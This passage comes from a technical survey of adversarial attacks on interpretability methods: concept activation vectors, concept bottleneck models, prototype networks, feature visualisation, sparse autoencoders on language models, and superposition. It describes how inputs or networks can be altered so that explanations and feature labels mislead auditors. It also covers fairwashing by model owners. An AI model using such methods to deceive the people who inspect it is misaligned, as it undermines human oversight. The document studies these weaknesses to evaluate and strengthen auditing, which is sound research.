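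In a targeted version of the attack, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures. The method then identified corgis as important to the network when it recognised honeycombs.

They also conclude that concept scores are brittle even without an attack, because adding random noise to the example images lowered them. The evidence for this is weaker, since noise reduced the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but by at most 0.08 at the other three.

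The attacker needs a copy of the network, or a similar one, and permission to alter the example images. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but researchers often share sets of example images, and one altered set would distort every explanation that uses it. An auditor who collects new images avoids this particular attack.

The measured sensitivity also depends on the comparison images. Suppose a layer has two units and the gradient of the zebra score is (3, −1). Striped images have average activations of (2, 2). If the comparison images average (0, 2), the direction from them to the striped images is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 3. If they average (2, 0), the direction is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −1, so stripes now appear to count against "zebra" even though the network and the striped images are the same. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*,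 built a simple attack that exploits this dependence and described the choice of comparison images as rather arbitrary. Brown and Kvinge's results do not depend on one lucky random draw, because they used 70 sets, but a model's owner could choose a comparison set deliberately.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept activation vectors describe a network that has already been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the concepts built in. One part of the model, g, turns an image x into scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak". A second part, f, computes the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A person can read the concept scores, correct a wrong one and have the model recompute the label.

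Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, showed that small pixel changes can alter the concepts a model detects without changing the label it predicts. Their attacker can erase detected concepts, introduce false ones, or do both. They tested the attacks on handwritten digits, the CUB bird photographs (200 species, 112 concepts), and knee X-rays (10 medical concepts). In one example, the attack left the model's estimate of a patient's arthritis severity unchanged but made it report a large bone spur that was not there. A doctor who believed this might recommend unnecessary treatment.

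The table shows how often the attack erased the concept it targeted. Joint training fits both parts of the model together, and sequential training fits the concepts first.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with attacked images | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Concepts first, then joint, with attacked images | 18% | 23% | 1% |

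Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training is more vulnerable because it lets concepts pick up accidental links with the label. The X-ray results don't fully support this, because when the attacker tried to disrupt all the concepts at once, the concept scores moved by an average of 1.06 after sequential training and 0.57 after joint training.

Training on attacked images reduced the average movement on the X-rays at least a hundredfold, to between 0.002 and 0.006. Gradient masking can also produce an improvement that large, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

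### The May 2026 study of bird images

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, asked how far the concept scores have to move before the label changes. The study used 15 of the 200 CUB species and 312 concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. A linear classifier turned the concepts into a label. If the correct class y leads another class t by m points, the smallest change to the concepts that closes the gap has length

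m / ‖wₜ − w_y‖,

where wₜ and w_y are the two classes' weights. This is the distance to a linear boundary again, measured in concepts instead of pixels.

For an ordinary model, the average distance was 0.46. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances:

| Weight on the defence | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
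| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

According to the abstract, the defence raises the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. No row of the table shows both results. The model with a distance of 4,249.58 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the one that lost only 2 points had a distance of 14.30.

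The largest distances, which are in the thousands, also cannot be true minimums. The model is right 61.6% of the time on 15 species, so it cannot be giving every photograph the same label. Replacing one bird's concept scores with those of a bird that the model assigns to another species always changes the label. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √312, or 17.7, so the true minimum cannot be larger than that.

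One possible cause is the full version of the attack formula, which requires the target class to beat every other class by exactly the same tiny margin. A real attacker only needs the target class to score highest, so the formula can greatly overestimate the change required.

It is also unclear how much the defence protects against pixel changes. Sridhar proves that the pixel change must be at least the concept change divided by L, the fastest rate at which concept scores can respond to pixels. If L were 100, a concept distance of 14.30 would guarantee only that the pixel distance is at least 0.143. By comparison, changing every value in a typical 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. Sridhar illustrates pixel attacks with two photographs, which are too few to settle the matter. Sridhar also presents concept-level attacks as previously unexplored, although Sinha and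 colleagues had attacked concepts through pixels more than three years earlier.

The result for the undefended model is more useful, and it shows a problem for anyone who corrects concepts by hand. A change of length 0.46 spread evenly over 312 concepts moves each score by about 0.026. Someone reading a list of concepts marked "present" or "absent" would notice almost nothing, because only scores very close to the cut-off would switch. The label would be wrong, but there would be no obvious concept to correct. Showing the exact scores would hardly help, since nobody can tell from a photograph whether a wing should score 0.71 or 0.74 for "striped".

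Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before computing the label would remove most of these shifts. The attacker would then have to push some concepts across the cut-off, and a person could catch those by checking the whole list against the photograph. But a single mistaken correction could change a right answer, because switching one concept from present to absent is a change of length 1, more than twice the average distance to a wrong label. Sridhar did not test correction by hand, so these predictions are based only on arithmetic.

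### Whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more robust

Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks resist attacks. Bader Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that bottlenecks could make labels harder to attack, while Sinha and colleagues found that the concepts themselves were fragile. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the two groups measured different things.

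One study compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network, using pictures from an image generator with its own layer of concepts. This layer let the researchers change a picture before the generator drew it, either by shifting the generator's numerical input, which alters the picture smoothly, or by switching named concepts on and off. Under a gradient attack, the bottleneck model resisted changes to the numerical input better than the ordinary classifier did, but it resisted changes to the concepts worse.

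Even the first advantage did not hold in every test. When Zhang and colleagues made random changes to bird pictures, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ordinary model at every strength they tried, although only one of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Adding concepts didn't reliably help either. On pictures of ten everyday classes, large random changes to the concepts altered 9.29% of the bottleneck model's labels and 9.42% of the ordinary model's when there were 27 concepts. With 36 concepts, they altered 3.11% of the bottleneck model's labels and 2.65% of the ordinary model's. All the pictures were synthetic, so results on real photographs may differ.

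Prototype networks are another design meant to be interpretable. They compare parts of an image with stored patches from training images, so the explanation for a bird might be that its wing looks like a stored wing. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored patches with the parts of car photographs whose activations were closest. The network still classified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations now showed birds resembling cars. Image parts that the network treats as similar may therefore look quite different to a person, and the usual bird patches hide this. Baniecki and Biecek report that concept bottlenecks resist this kind of manipulation. These networks learn named concepts from labelled data and have no stored patches to swap.

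### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation shows what a single unit in a network responds to. Software starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to maximise the unit's activation. If the result is full of feathers, a researcher might conclude that the unit detects birds.

This search resembles an adversarial attack with no limit on the size of the change, and it usually produces an image unlike any photograph. The unit may behave differently on such images than on real ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added small circuits to a network so that the visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network handles natural images. The same weakness lets a biased model fool LIME and SHAP.

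*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) examines how a model owner could alter a network to change its visualisations, and the resulting risk of fairwashing. In 2024, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues proposed a manipulation that leaves the architecture unchanged, so an auditor could not detect it by looking for extra circuits.

Geirhos and colleagues found that even unaltered networks process these synthetic images very differently from natural ones, so the concern also applies when a network's owner is honest. They also proved that feature visualisation can reliably describe only an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. An auditor can at least check whether real photographs that contain the visualised pattern also activate the unit.

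A variant called faceted feature visualisation uses a concept activation vector to steer the image towards a chosen concept, such as stripes, so attacks on the vector can also affect the visualisation. When Brown and Kvinge used the same altered images as before, the visualisations no longer looked striped. On a measure of visual difference, two ordinary runs with different striped images were 0.26 apart, while the attacked run was 1.34 from one and 1.39 from the other.

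### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs, which makes it hard to label. Sparse autoencoders look for features that are easier to name. They rewrite a layer's activations h as a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero:

z = φ(Wh + b), and h ≈ W′z + b′.

The function φ keeps the largest entries, or those above a threshold, and sets the rest to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

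Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these features are stable in three open language models. The attacker may change or add one token (a word or part of a word) in a short text. The attacker uses gradients to find promising replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. In the main experiment, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features, only 20% to 30% of the originally active features remained active after an attack meant to change as many as possible. An attack meant to make the active features match those of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap. Attacks on one feature at a time switched more than 60% of the selected features on or off, except when the attacker tried to switch on the least active features, some of which may never activate for any input.

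Li and colleagues also checked whether the language model's own activations still contained the main subject. They trained simple linear classifiers to recognise, for instance, business headlines or positive reviews from the activations. After the attack, the share of texts these classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2. The attack had therefore changed the autoencoder's description much more than this broad information in the activations.

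The activations may still have moved noticeably in some respects, since a classifier can recognise a headline as business news after many details have changed. One token can also matter a great deal in a text of 5 to 30 tokens. Adding "not", for example, can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a different feature is then the correct response.

A test with synonyms partly addresses this objection. Replacing one word with a synonym, which should barely alter the meaning, changed about 30% of the active features, but none of the individual features the researchers had selected switched on or off. Part of the instability may come from features near the cut-off. If three features score 0.90, 0.51 and 0.49 and φ keeps the top two, a shift of 0.02 in each of the lower scores can replace half the list. An explanation based on one strongly active feature is therefore probably more stable under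 ordinary rewording than one based on the full list, although a deliberate attack can change both.

### Features that share directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that networks store features in superposition, representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks in 2022 and suggested a link with adversarial examples. A layer with two dimensions has only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. The overlap does little harm in normal data because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate unusual combinations.

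Suppose each feature is evidence for one class, and the network stores the features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). It measures a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original input | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| What the network measures | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
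| What the network measures | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The attacker has added a little evidence for class 3. Class 3's direction overlaps with the other two, so the added evidence lowers the network's measurement for class 1 and raises it for class 2. The label changes to class 2, although the strongest evidence is still for class 1. If the network had three dimensions and the directions were perpendicular, the measurements would equal the evidence and the label would be correct.

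Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built networks of this kind with up to 90 classes and a middle layer a third as wide. They worked out the best attack from the feature directions and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, against about 0 for random changes. Close agreement is expected whether or not features overlap, because the best attack in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient.

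Stevinson and colleagues' results on transfer are better evidence. When two networks' features were arranged differently, only 5% of attacks on one network worked on the other, and this rose to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. They also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, though they had inserted a narrow layer into most of these. Ordinary classifiers have similar constraints. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

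*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much overlap between features in non-robust models as in robust ones, and found that attacked inputs activated many overlapping features at once. But adversarial training changes what a network learns as well as how it stores it. Lower overlap could be a side effect of learning fewer features, so the comparison doesn't show that overlap caused the vulnerability.

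Attacks can also succeed without superposition. The linear classifier whose prediction changed after shifts of 0.1 in 784 pixels computes only one score, so it has no second feature to interfere with the first. Stevinson and colleagues accept this and present superposition as one sufficient cause among several. Superposition could help explain the adversarial examples from which new networks learned nothing useful, since interference can change a label without adding real evidence for the new class. The non-robust features account better fits the mislabelled images from which a new network learned to classify normal photographs, because their perturbations contained such evidence.
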